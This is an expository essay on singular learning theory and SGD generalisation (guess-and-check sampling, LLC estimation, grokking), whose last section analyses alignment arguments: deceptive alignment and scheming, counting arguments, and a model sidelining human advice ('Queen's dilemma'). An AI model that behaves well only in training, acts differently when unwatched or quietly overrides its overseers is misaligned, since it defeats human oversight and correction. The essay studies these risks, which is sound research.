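For a very small task, we can sample finite networks directly by drawing random weights until a network fits. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023 and called the method "guess and check". They reported that the guessed networks generalised about as well as trained ones with a similar loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. They concluded that SGD has only a secondary effect on generalisation. *Neural Redshift* reports that their result still holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to have no simplicity bias. It therefore attributes the result to the parameter-function map.

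Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement partly to the initial weights Chiang and colleagues used for SGD. They drew every weight between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training almost stops while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Rescaling the weights of a layer doesn't change which class a ReLU network of this kind chooses, so the initial scale doesn't affect guess and check.

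For each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that correctly separated 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The table lists their results alongside two from Mingard and colleagues.

| Task | Training examples | Test error, gradient descent | Test error, Bayesian draws or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 10,000 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Radar data on the ionosphere | 301 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
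| 0 or 7, large initial weights | 16 | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| 0 or 7, standard initial weights | 16 | 3.7% | about 17% |

With standard initial weights, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check. Widening the network also improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check. Adding layers harmed both about equally, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and the benefit of width to SGD.

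The two studies differ in how they define a fit as well as in the amount of data. Guess and check accepts a network that barely gets the training answers right, while SGD keeps increasing its margin of confidence. On the odd and even digits, the Bayesian learner had to match target values of 1 and −1, which also rewards a margin. Watanabe's posterior rewards confidence too, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to each correct answer. So part of the gap that Peleg and Hein found may come from how guess and check defines a fit. Their experiments are also limited to two classes and very few examples, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function chosen at random fits 16 such labels once in 65,536 tries on average.

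### Wide and deep matrices

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guessing can be worse than gradient descent when the learner uses a product of weight matrices to recover a low-rank matrix from too few measurements. In one experiment, the learner had 15 measurements of a rank-one 5×5 matrix.

As the hidden layer of a two-matrix network widens, the entries of a random product behave increasingly like independent random numbers. The measurements then provide no information about the rest of the matrix, so guess and check does no better than picking a random matrix without looking at the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the matrix well at every width tested. Adding layers, however, helps guess and check when the target has rank one. A product of many random matrices is usually close to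 rank one, so guess and check approaches perfect generalisation on such a target as the network gets deeper.

In linear networks, λ similarly depended on the rank at hidden width 10 but not at width 20, and the dependence was stronger in deeper networks. So in a wide two-matrix network, gradient descent finds simple matrices even though they don't have a lower λ and guess and check isn't more likely to find them.

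We can see one reason in a product ab that has to reach a target s. If a and b both start at 0.001, each grows roughly as e^(st), where t is training time. At t = 7, a target of 1 is mostly learned, while for a target of 0.5 the product is still only about 0.001. Gradient descent from small weights therefore learns the strongest directions of a matrix first and leaves the others near zero, which gives a low rank. This preference comes from the starting point and the order of learning, not from the volume of solutions.

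The theorem about width describes what happens as the network gets wider while the tolerance, which sets how closely the learner must fit the measurements, stays fixed. Watanabe instead keeps the network fixed and shrinks the tolerance. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that guess and check might still generalise at any given width if the tolerance were small enough.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the earlier guarantee for randomly drawn networks to deep ReLU networks whose weights can take any value in a range. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling W doubles the number of examples needed, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. For fixed data, the guarantee becomes useless as W grows, so it is compatible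 with the result about wide matrices. Madhow and Wang note that drawing random networks until one fits the data isn't feasible in practice. Their theorem shows that a network can generalise without gradient descent, but not that trained networks generalise for this reason.

### Parities and pseudorandom functions

Some functions are easy for a Bayesian learner but very hard for gradient descent. In the discussion of *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman and a reader gave parities as an example. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The learner has to find out which k bits matter.

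With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible rules. Each wrong rule agrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so after 50 random examples the chance that at least one wrong rule still fits is below 2%. A Bayesian learner that considers only these rules therefore needs about 50 examples. According to the reader, a neural network needs an amount of computation close to n^k, which here is 10^20.

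The rule is hard to learn because partial knowledge of it is almost useless. Someone who knows nine of the ten relevant bits can still only guess the answer. Changing the weight on any one bit hardly affects the loss, and the gradient signal about the rule shrinks exponentially as k grows. The reader also recalled an experiment in which the answer was the parity of several simple image judgements. Training stalled at about four judgements, but worked with up to 20 when the network was also given the correct answer to each one.

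Pseudorandom functions are hard for a different reason. A short program with a secret key produces outputs that no fast method can distinguish from random ones. A large enough network can contain this program, and if the key has 128 bits, a Bayesian learner that knows the program needs little more than 128 yes-or-no examples to identify the key. But SGD can't learn the function in a reasonable time, because that would provide a fast way to tell the outputs from random ones. It can memorise a training set, but it will do no better than chance on new inputs.

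Parities and pseudorandom functions both have short programs, so a preference for short programs cannot fully describe gradient descent. If the cryptography is secure, no theorem can show that SGD approximates the Bayesian posterior on every task. Mingard and colleagues found agreement between SGD and the Bayesian posterior on tasks that networks learn well. This agreement may hold for most natural data, but we cannot assume that it extends to tasks where the path to a good solution is hard to find.

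Furman adds that what SGD learns first can affect what it learns later. For example, a network finds the product x₁x₂x₃ more easily if the target also contains x₁ and x₁x₂, because learning each term helps it find the next. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on such a history, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the examples, and their order makes no difference.

### Vanishing gradients

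Furman nonetheless thinks that degeneracy affects SGD, though by a different mechanism than in Bayesian learning. At a degenerate setting, the slope of the loss is zero in the free directions and nearly zero nearby, so SGD does not easily leave. A dead neuron is the extreme case because its weights receive no gradient, so training cannot revive it.

A Bayesian learner uses no gradients. It favours degenerate parameter settings because they have a larger volume of low loss around them. Furman says that this mechanism and the one in gradient descent both push towards degenerate solutions, but they are separate and can favour different settings. For example, if the target is ab = 1, the gradient vanishes at a = b = 0, where the fit is bad. SGD can stay near that point for a long time, while a Bayesian learner with enough data gives the region almost no probability.

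Gradient descent and Bayesian learning can also favour different settings among those that fit perfectly. In the cross-shaped example (ab)², gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 ends on an arm of the cross, at a = 0.62 and b = 0. The gradient is zero everywhere on the cross, so the weights stay there instead of moving towards the centre. From uniformly random starts, about 3.5% of runs end in the central square, where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero, but 42% of the settings with a loss below one millionth are in that square. Vanishing gradients can keep SGD near a degenerate setting it has already reached, but they do not give it the Bayesian preference for the centre.

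### Weight decay

Weight decay does move the weights towards the centre of the cross. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so on an arm where b = 0 it keeps shrinking a until both weights are zero. A trained network may therefore have a low λ because weight decay made its weights small, even if gradient descent has no preference for degeneracy.

The same penalty probably causes grokking in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. Once such a network has memorised its training pairs, the loss is almost flat, and the penalty becomes the main force on the weights. The penalty favours the trigonometric solution because its weights are smaller.

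A Bayesian learner can have this preference too, if its prior gives less probability to large weights. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero. If that prior has a variance of 1, and the squared weights of two solutions add up to 1,000 and 1,200, the prior density is e^100 times higher at the first. In the free energy formula, this advantage is part of the constant term, not the λ term. So when a network with weight decay groks, we cannot conclude that it preferred the more degenerate solution.

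Vaintrob also points out that networks able to learn the general solution to modular addition sometimes memorise instead. He thinks we cannot explain this without distinguishing SGD from Bayesian sampling. Skalse replies that the memorised solution has some posterior probability, so training should sometimes find it, and asks whether this happens more often than the theory predicts. Guess and check could not answer that question, because a random function would fit the roughly 3,800 training pairs with a probability of about 10^−7,800.

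## What do measurements on trained networks show?

Nobody can calculate λ for most trained networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They have used these estimates to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise, and to follow λ during training.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The method, from Lau and colleagues, measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights move at random around a trained setting θ*:

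1. Record the training loss at the trained setting, L_n(θ*).
2. Draw many settings θ with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²). The constant β sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards θ*.
3. Subtract the starting loss from the average loss of the draws, and multiply by nβ. The result is the estimated LLC.

This works because of the volume law. If m = 1 and we ignore the pull, the volume of settings with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampling weights those settings by e^(−nβε). The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For example, if the loss is w², the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals this variance, so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value of λ. If m is greater than 1, the estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/log(nβ).

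Researchers make the draws using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step, the sampler moves the weights slightly down the slope of the loss on a random batch, pulls them towards θ*, and adds random noise. Over enough small steps, it visits settings in roughly the right proportions. Cullen and colleagues ran it three times for each estimate, discarding the first 100 steps and keeping the next 600.

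### What can go wrong

When Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained model with different values of γ and different step sizes, the results varied by orders of magnitude. A model with one parameter and loss aw² shows how γ can have this effect. The exact λ is 1/2 for any positive a, but the expected estimate is

nβa / (2nβa + γ)

The table uses nβ = 30. Cullen and colleagues used that value with γ = 5.

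| Loss | Exact λ | Estimate, γ = 0.05 | Estimate, γ = 5 | Estimate, γ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.01w² | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

A strong pull keeps the weights so close to θ* that the loss barely rises, so the parameter seems not to matter. Researchers therefore keep the settings fixed and compare estimates instead of trusting their absolute values.

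Rankings are more reliable than absolute values, but they can also be wrong. Suppose one solution has ten parameters that each contribute w² to the loss, and another has twenty that each contribute 0.01w². Their exact values of λ are 5 and 10. With γ = 0.05 the estimates are 5.0 and 9.2, but with γ = 5 they are 4.6 and 1.1, which reverses the order. A ranking is more convincing if it holds over a range of settings.

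Lakkapragada tested the estimator on ordinary polynomials, where λ is about half the degree. The estimates were lower than that, and lowest when he restricted the inputs to a narrow interval around zero. A likely explanation is that high powers of x hardly affect the loss there. When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is never more than one millionth, so its coefficient behaves like the parameter in the table's second row. Lakkapragada instead suggests that the restriction makes the model singular because different polynomials might agree on the interval, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

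The estimate also depends on the sampler's step size. If the steps are too small, the weights hardly move and the estimate is close to zero. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable or leaves the region around θ*.

The method also assumes that θ* is a minimum of the loss, which is usually false in the middle of training. If the loss is w² and we start at w = 1 with nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the sampler moves downhill and the estimate is about −29, although λ can never be negative. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, reduced this problem by sampling only in directions at right angles to the slope, but their estimates away from a minimum were still much more sensitive to the settings than estimates at a minimum.

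Even a well-behaved estimate describes the loss at a particular tolerance, not in the limit that defines λ. This is consistent with Vaintrob's interpretation of the estimates as thermodynamic quantities.

### Generalising and memorising networks

Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks on addition modulo p for primes up to 53. In the networks that generalised, the estimated LLC grew in proportion to p, at close to 8p. Their theoretical value for a network with one trigonometric circuit is 4p. They suggest that the networks needed at least two circuits to reach their low loss, which would account for the factor of two.

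Two further findings support the idea that redundant parts add little to λ. At p = 53, networks learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimated λ values were within about 10% of one another. Making the network more than three times larger raised the estimate only slightly.

To get networks that memorised, they replaced addition with a random operation, in which each pair has an arbitrary answer that stays the same if a and b are swapped, so there is no general rule to learn. The LLC estimate for these networks grew roughly as the number of training pairs, 0.8p², plus a constant. At p = 25, the formula for generalising networks gives 200, while the one for memorising networks gives 500 before adding the constant. The generalising networks therefore had the lower LLC, and the gap widened as p grew.

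The fit for memorising networks held only for p up to about 25, because these networks had trouble memorising larger tables. It is also unclear why the estimate should match the number of training pairs. The pairs (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, so the 500 training pairs at p = 25 contain only about 308 separate facts on average.

A more serious limitation is that the two kinds of network learned different tasks. The comparison shows that a network implementing a regular operation can be more degenerate than one implementing an arbitrary operation, but not that a network that could either memorise or generalise on the same data would tend to generalise. The earlier comparison between matrices of different rank had the same limitation.

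To compare LLC estimates on the same data, Panickssery and Vaintrob's *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* estimated the LLC repeatedly while networks learned the task. The LLC curve closely followed the loss on unseen pairs, even though it was calculated only from the training pairs. However, one reader could not tell from the curve where generalisation began, and pointed out that the falling training loss might explain the estimate's early rise.

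### Formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising region with a higher LLC to a generalising region with a lower one. They derived formulas for both LLCs in a small network with 2p inputs, K hidden neurons that square their inputs, and p outputs.

For memorisation, they assume that the weights into the hidden neurons stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights learn. λ is then between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for the widths they consider. For generalisation, they let all the weights vary. Each neuron has 3p weights, but these can be rescaled without changing the output, so only 3p − 1 directions matter and λ is K(3p − 1)/2.

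The table gives the values for p = 53 and K = 1,024, the size they used in their main experiment.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| λ of the memorising solution | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| λ of the generalising solution | 80,896 |
| Half the number of weights | 81,408 |

The formulas therefore give the generalising solution the higher λ, the opposite of what the account of grokking requires. The comparison is unfair because the first formula leaves out two thirds of the weights. But the second formula gives a λ of almost exactly half the number of weights, so the only degeneracy it includes is the scaling that every solution shares.

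The formula for generalisation also assumes that the solution is typical for a network of that width, and Cullen and colleagues warn that a trained network may have a lower λ. If the network effectively uses only K′ neurons, λ falls to K′(3p − 1)/2. At p = 53, the generalising solution's λ would be below the whole range for memorisation only if it used at most 35 of its 1,024 neurons.

The training data also limit λ. The network trained on 40% of the 2,809 pairs, with 53 outputs for each pair. At a smooth set of solutions with zero training loss, λ can be at most half the total number of outputs, or about 29,800. The formula gives a larger value because it assumes that the loss can distinguish all quadratic functions, which the loss on a limited set of pairs cannot do. So the formula cannot give the LLC of the training loss at this width.

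Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC estimates grew linearly with both p and K. They take this as support for their formula for generalisation. But the upper limit for memorisation, pK/2, also grows linearly with both, and so does half the number of weights, so we can't tell from this result which of these the estimates follow.

The growth of λ with width counts against one version of the simplicity argument. If a wide network contained a small solution plus spare neurons, its λ should hardly increase with width. Cullen and colleagues found that λ increased in proportion to width, even though networks of every width generalised, and they conclude that the wider networks were not just small ones with redundant neurons added. Panickssery and Vaintrob found much weaker growth in a different architecture. How much extra neurons add to λ may therefore depend on the architecture or on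 how the sampler works.

### The LLC during grokking

The measurements Cullen and colleagues made during training fit their account better than the formulas do. They trained the network with p = 53 from 100 random starts. It soon fitted the training pairs but still failed on unseen pairs. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The network therefore had a lower estimated LLC when it generalised than at the peak, with the same data, architecture and sampler settings.

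The total curvature of the loss rose and fell with the LLC until the network generalised, so during grokking the LLC added little information beyond this simpler measure. Afterwards, the LLC continued to fall while the curvature rose. This could happen if the network stopped depending on some directions in parameter space but became more sensitive in others.

Larger learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak LLC. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps keep training away from the more complex memorising regions, but stress that this is an interpretation, not a result derived from the theory.

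Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts when grokking happens. He trained 500 networks at p = 53 and estimated the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. He proposed that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy, based on a law about the speed of chemical reactions. The fitted line had a consistent negative slope but explained little of the variation. He calls this consistent with his hypothesis, although his equation as written would give a positive slope. In a second experiment, on 60 small networks that learn polygons, the direction of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he judged the result inconclusive.

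He also mentions a case in which a model that memorised its data had a lower LLC than one that generalised. Both were fitted to a sine wave. The first was a wide ReLU network, and the second was a linear regression on sines and cosines. He did not present the measurements, but the result is plausible, since a wide network has many redundant weights and the regression has none. It shows that if two models have different architectures, we cannot tell from their LLCs alone which one generalises.

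### Transformers

In transformers, the estimated LLC mostly rises during training. *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks it in a small language model and in a transformer that learned linear regression. The paper divides training into stages by whether the LLC was rising or falling, and these stages coincided with changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour. The LLC rose in most stages as the loss fell, but it decreased in some. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) also reports rising estimates in the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

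Training moves steadily towards solutions with a higher λ, so networks don't simply prefer a low one. A network that ignores its input and always gives the same probabilities has a low λ, but it predicts badly. The free energy formula allows λ to rise if the loss falls enough. With a million examples, a drop in loss of 0.0014 per example makes up for an increase of 100 in λ.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a clearer case in *Dynamics of transient structure in in-context linear regression transformers*. Each input to their transformer is a list of examples that follow some linear rule, and the network has to predict the next answer. During training, the rules come from a fixed collection. There are two good ways to do the task:

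- A general solution estimates the rule from the examples alone, by ridge regression (ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients). It also works for rules outside the collection.
- A specialised solution compares the examples with the rules in the collection. It predicts better during training, because it has fewer possibilities to consider, but it can fail on new rules.

When the collection was of intermediate size, the transformer first behaved like the general solution, then moved towards the specialised one. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. Their LLC estimates support this explanation because the specialised solution is more complex but has a lower loss on the training distribution.

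This is the reverse of grokking, where a general solution replaces a memorised one. Both can happen if training trades complexity against loss. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so a small difference in complexity could determine which one the network learns. In the regression task, the specialised solution predicts better, and this advantage can outweigh its greater complexity. The general solution had a low λ in both cases, but training on the regression task moved the network away from that solution.

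A preference for low λ might still decide between solutions with equal loss. The transformer measurements cannot test this, because the loss changes along with the LLC. A trade-off between loss and λ can also explain either a rise or a fall in the LLC after the fact. To test it, we have to use separate measurements of loss and λ to predict when one solution will replace the other, as Chen and colleagues did for pentagons and hexagons. Their prediction was for a Bayesian sampler at different sample sizes, so a prediction for gradient descent would also have to relate sample size to training time.

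Urdshals and colleagues compared LLC estimates with how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation over a selected range of training checkpoints. This is useful evidence that the estimates capture a real property of large models. But both methods measure how well a model tolerates changes to its weights, so their agreement doesn't show that a low LLC goes with a simple algorithm.

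### What would show that λ is the cause?

Networks that generalise on modular addition often have a low estimated LLC. This does not show that training selected their solutions because of the low LLC. Weight decay, for example, could lower the LLC as a side effect of shrinking the weights. Or gradient descent might find the trigonometric algorithm for an unrelated reason, and that algorithm might happen to have a low LLC.

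The timing does not settle the question either. The LLC estimate could fall during grokking because the network loses its memorised solution after the general one has already taken over, in which case the fall would be a result of the switch to the general solution rather than its cause.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes two tests for whether a component of a network causes a behaviour. One is to remove the component and see whether the behaviour disappears, and the other is to activate only that component and see whether the behaviour appears. We cannot remove λ, because it is a property of a region of parameter space, but we can change it and see whether training reaches a different solution.

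Such an experiment would need two solutions that fit the same data equally well. It would vary the gap in λ between them while keeping their losses, the sizes of their weights and their prior volumes at a coarse tolerance as similar as possible. Rewriting some of the weights can change λ, as when b³ replaced b in the earlier polynomial models. Using different training data could also change λ, but would probably change the losses too.

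The experimenter would then train many networks from random starts, without weight decay, and count how often each solution appears. For a Bayesian learner with enough data, if two solutions differ by 3 in λ, each doubling of the data should multiply the odds in favour of the more degenerate one by 8. The effect of prior volume should stay the same, so varying the amount of data would separate the two effects.

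As a check, a Bayesian sampler should run on the same networks. If the sampler's odds changed as predicted but gradient descent's did not, the preference would be a property of Bayesian learning, not ordinary training.

Rewriting the weights also changes the gradients. Near b = 0, for instance, b³ has almost no slope, so gradient descent might stay there even if λ had no influence. The experiment would therefore need several versions of the network with the same λ but different gradients. If the choice of solution followed λ in all of them, λ would be a much more likely cause than any one set of gradients.

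The Clock and the Pizza would be a natural pair to test, because both algorithms solve modular addition and researchers can tell them apart in the weights. But their answers have different margins, so the experimenter would first have to match their losses. Otherwise a preference for one might only reflect a better fit.

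## How do arguments about AI alignment use the claim?

If training favored some solutions because of their lower λ, that would matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Two solutions can give the same answers throughout training and still behave differently once people start using the system. Some researchers regard a preference for simple solutions as a hazard, because the simplest solution may not be the one the developers intended. Others use the preference to judge how likely a model is to deceive its developers. Others hope singular learning theory can help developers choose training data that lead to the solution they want.

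### Simpler than the developers intended

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that most current alignment methods work by changing the data. For example, developers train a language model on examples of good answers, or on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The team, which includes Murfet, argues that such methods can fail even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. The argument has four steps:

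1. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A model may be able to follow a shortcut that agrees with them on most training inputs and uses fewer effective parameters.
2. The intended solution has the lowest population loss, but the shortcut's loss is only slightly higher, and its λ is lower.
3. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut until it has enough data.
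4. Gradient descent behaves similarly, with training steps in place of examples, so training may reach the shortcut and perhaps stay there.

If we ignore the constant terms, the learner prefers the shortcut as long as n/log n is smaller than the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. Suppose the shortcut's λ is 50 lower, and its loss is 5 higher on each example where it fails. The table shows how much data the learner needs before it prefers the intended solution.

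| How often the shortcut fails | Examples needed | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,100 | about 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 million | about 140 |
| 1 in 1 million | 190 million | about 190 |
| Never in training | No number is enough | 0 |

As cases where the shortcut fails become rarer, the number of them the learner needs rises only slowly. Developers who knew where the shortcut failed could therefore add a few hundred such cases to the data instead of collecting millions more examples.

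The last row describes a worse problem. If the shortcut never fails in training, it has the same loss as the intended solution, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the shortcut. The two solutions differ only on inputs that don't appear in training, so they get the same results on tests that resemble the training data. This is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that standard evaluations cannot show that a widely used system is safe.

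Only the third step follows from Watanabe's theorems, and only when their conditions hold. The second is a conjecture, since nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same language model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the theory as a proof of concept and say that training could, in theory, behave this way.

For the fourth step, they cite the transformer that learned linear regression and moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one. But the simpler solution was the general one, so a stronger preference for simplicity would have made the transformer behave better in new situations. Even if training does favour a low λ, we cannot tell whether this is dangerous without knowing which solutions are available.

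*You Are What You Eat* describes another danger, in which a model learns a real pattern in the data that developers don't want it to act on. A very capable model might correctly learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and then sideline their advice without openly contradicting them. Murfet calls this the "Queen's dilemma".

The theory also fits reinforcement learning less well than some other kinds of training. Watanabe's theorems assume that data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet this assumption, because the model learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour affects which data it receives next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that any theory of how data shape a model has to deal with this, because developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning.

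### The simplicity argument for scheming

A model might behave well in training only because this helps it to pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger calls such a model deceptively aligned in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Joe Carlsmith calls it a schemer in his report *Scheming AIs*, which examines the arguments for expecting such models. A successful schemer behaves in training exactly as an aligned model would, so we have to ask which of the two the inductive bias favours.

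Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough to produce a model that fully understands what its developers want. He compares three kinds of model that would all do equally well:

| Kind of model | What its goal must specify |
|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Everything the developers want |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reliable way to find out what the developers want |
| Deceptively aligned | Any goal that extends far enough into the future |

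He then argues as follows:

1. Training favours the algorithm that takes the least code to specify in the weights.
2. All three models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so only their goals differ in length.
3. A schemer's goal can be very short, such as collecting gold coins for ever. The model can work out from its knowledge of the world that it should behave well for now, so the weights don't have to specify good behaviour separately.
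4. The more complicated the developers' wishes are, the longer an aligned model's goal has to be. Beyond some point, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

Hubinger thinks it is hard to specify how an aligned model could reliably refer to what it already knows about the developers' wishes. A duckling can find its mother with a very simple rule, following the first thing it sees, but it will follow a person if it sees a person first.

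Hubinger measures the schemer's advantage in bits. If an aligned model takes 10 more bits to specify, the odds against it are about 1,000 to 1, and developers might overcome them fairly easily. If it takes 10,000 more bits, the odds are about 10^3,010 to 1, and developers might have to redesign training. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth, and his guess that schemers have the advantage at all is tentative.

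A preference for fast algorithms would favour aligned models over schemers, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning to decide how to behave. But Hubinger expects this preference to be weak in useful models. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalised worst, which he takes as evidence that real data favour short algorithms over fast ones.

In this argument, simplicity means program length, not λ. Hubinger supports the first step with grokking and with Mingard and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. Neither is strong evidence for that step. Weight decay may explain grokking in the standard example. Mingard and colleagues tested their networks on images like those they were trained on, but a schemer and an aligned model would differ in unfamiliar situations.

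Hubinger also considers the case where the outcome depends heavily on the path of training. He argues that a model with imperfect short-term goals can then improve quickly if those goals become long-term ones, because it would have a reason to do whatever training rewards. This argument doesn't require training to prefer simple algorithms.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what simplicity means and how gradient descent selects for it. Singular learning theory defines simplicity precisely and, for a Bayesian learner, also specifies how learning selects for it. But applying the theory to scheming would require estimating λ for a schemer and for an aligned model.

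### Counting schemers and counting memorisers

A related argument is that we should expect training to produce a schemer because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so there are many more possible schemers than aligned models. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He finds a "hazy" version more convincing, although he admits it is not especially principled. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

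Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to new ones. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training problems can give any of these sums on each of the other 99,999,008, so almost every function that fits gets nearly all the new problems wrong.

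Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain this. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though bad solutions lay close to its path through parameter space.

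According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The result depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we list every long-term goal separately, schemers seem almost certain, but if we list only "schemer" and "not a schemer", the probability of a schemer is 50%.

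Several people discussing their essay answered that we should count programs instead of functions. One imagined a program containing the words "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. This program is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and it also has more versions, because the unused memory can take many values. Bushnaq's Bayesian learner prefers short programs for the same reason. On this view, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same argument, and it doesn't imply that networks memorise, because the rule for addition is much shorter than a table of answers.

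Hubinger agreed that counting functions is never sound. He would be happy to count the settings of a real network's weights, but he thinks we don't understand them well enough.

This reply rebuts the parody about memorising, but it means the counting argument can't support its conclusion by itself. The conclusion now depends on whether schemers have shorter descriptions or occupy more of parameter space. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, states the general form of such arguments with the condition that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. An inductive bias would be such a reason, so we can't apply the argument until we know what the inductive bias is.

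Belrose and Pope also criticise the simplicity argument itself. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling schemers simple just repeats the claim that they are likely. For the everyday meaning of "simple", they offer another parody of the argument, in which a network could memorise its training data and return the same answer to everything else. This seems simpler than giving the right answers.

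The second parody is weaker than it looks, because the network would still have to store its answers to the 992 training problems. At about 14 bits each, these would take about 14,000 bits in total, far more than a program for addition needs. Hubinger compares the length of whole models, so his argument doesn't favour the memorising network.

Belrose and Pope also point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. But networks learn modular addition, whose output also changes sharply with its inputs. A bias towards smooth functions can make some solutions harder to reach without ruling them out, so it does not by itself justify such a low probability.

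In the discussion, Belrose said that she does not use "simplicity" to mean the prior of Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs. If Furman's hypothesis in *Deep learning as program synthesis* is right, program length is more relevant than she allows, and Hubinger's first step becomes more plausible. The other steps would still need support, since the hypothesis does not imply that a schemer has a shorter program than an aligned model.

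### Would a schemer have a low λ?

We can restate Hubinger's argument in terms of λ, although the exchange about scheming does not. A schemer and an aligned model that behave identically in training have equal loss, so λ could determine which one a Bayesian learner with enough data favors.

Suppose 1,000 weights specify a model's goal. In a schemer, changing them would replace one long-term goal with another, but the model would still behave well in training, so these weights would add nothing to λ. In an aligned model, a small change in any of them might affect its answers, so they could add 1/2 each, or 500 in total.

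But the schemer also has to work out how to behave. If this takes 800 additional weights that affect its answers in training, they add 400 to λ, and the schemer's λ is 100 lower than the aligned model's. If it takes 1,200, they add 600, and its λ is 100 higher. Under the theory, either difference implies very large odds, but we can't use it to determine which figure is right.

The calculation also assumes that a model stores its goal separately from the machinery for pursuing it. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because a general planner that could serve any goal is hard to learn. They expect networks to learn habits suited to their training tasks, and they see a goal as a way of describing those habits. If they are right, there may be no group of weights that we could vary to change the goal without changing behaviour in training.

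λ also depends on the architecture, and Skalse notes that architectures may differ in how readily they produce goal-directed behaviour. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning might use the same general skills to plan a deception as to solve a mathematics problem, while a model that has to answer in one pass might need special circuits for it. The additional 800 or 1,200 weights could then shrink to almost none in one architecture and grow in another. And since redundancy can lower λ in a longer program, a schemer with a shorter description need not have a lower λ.

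Another difficulty with using λ to predict dangerous behaviour is that a low λ may not mean a competent schemer is likely. The part of a schemer that would carry out its plan never affects its answers in training, so the weights in that part can change freely without raising the loss. This lowers λ, but most nearby settings of the weights may contain a broken plan or none at all. A low λ could mean only that training leaves behaviour in unfamiliar situations undetermined.

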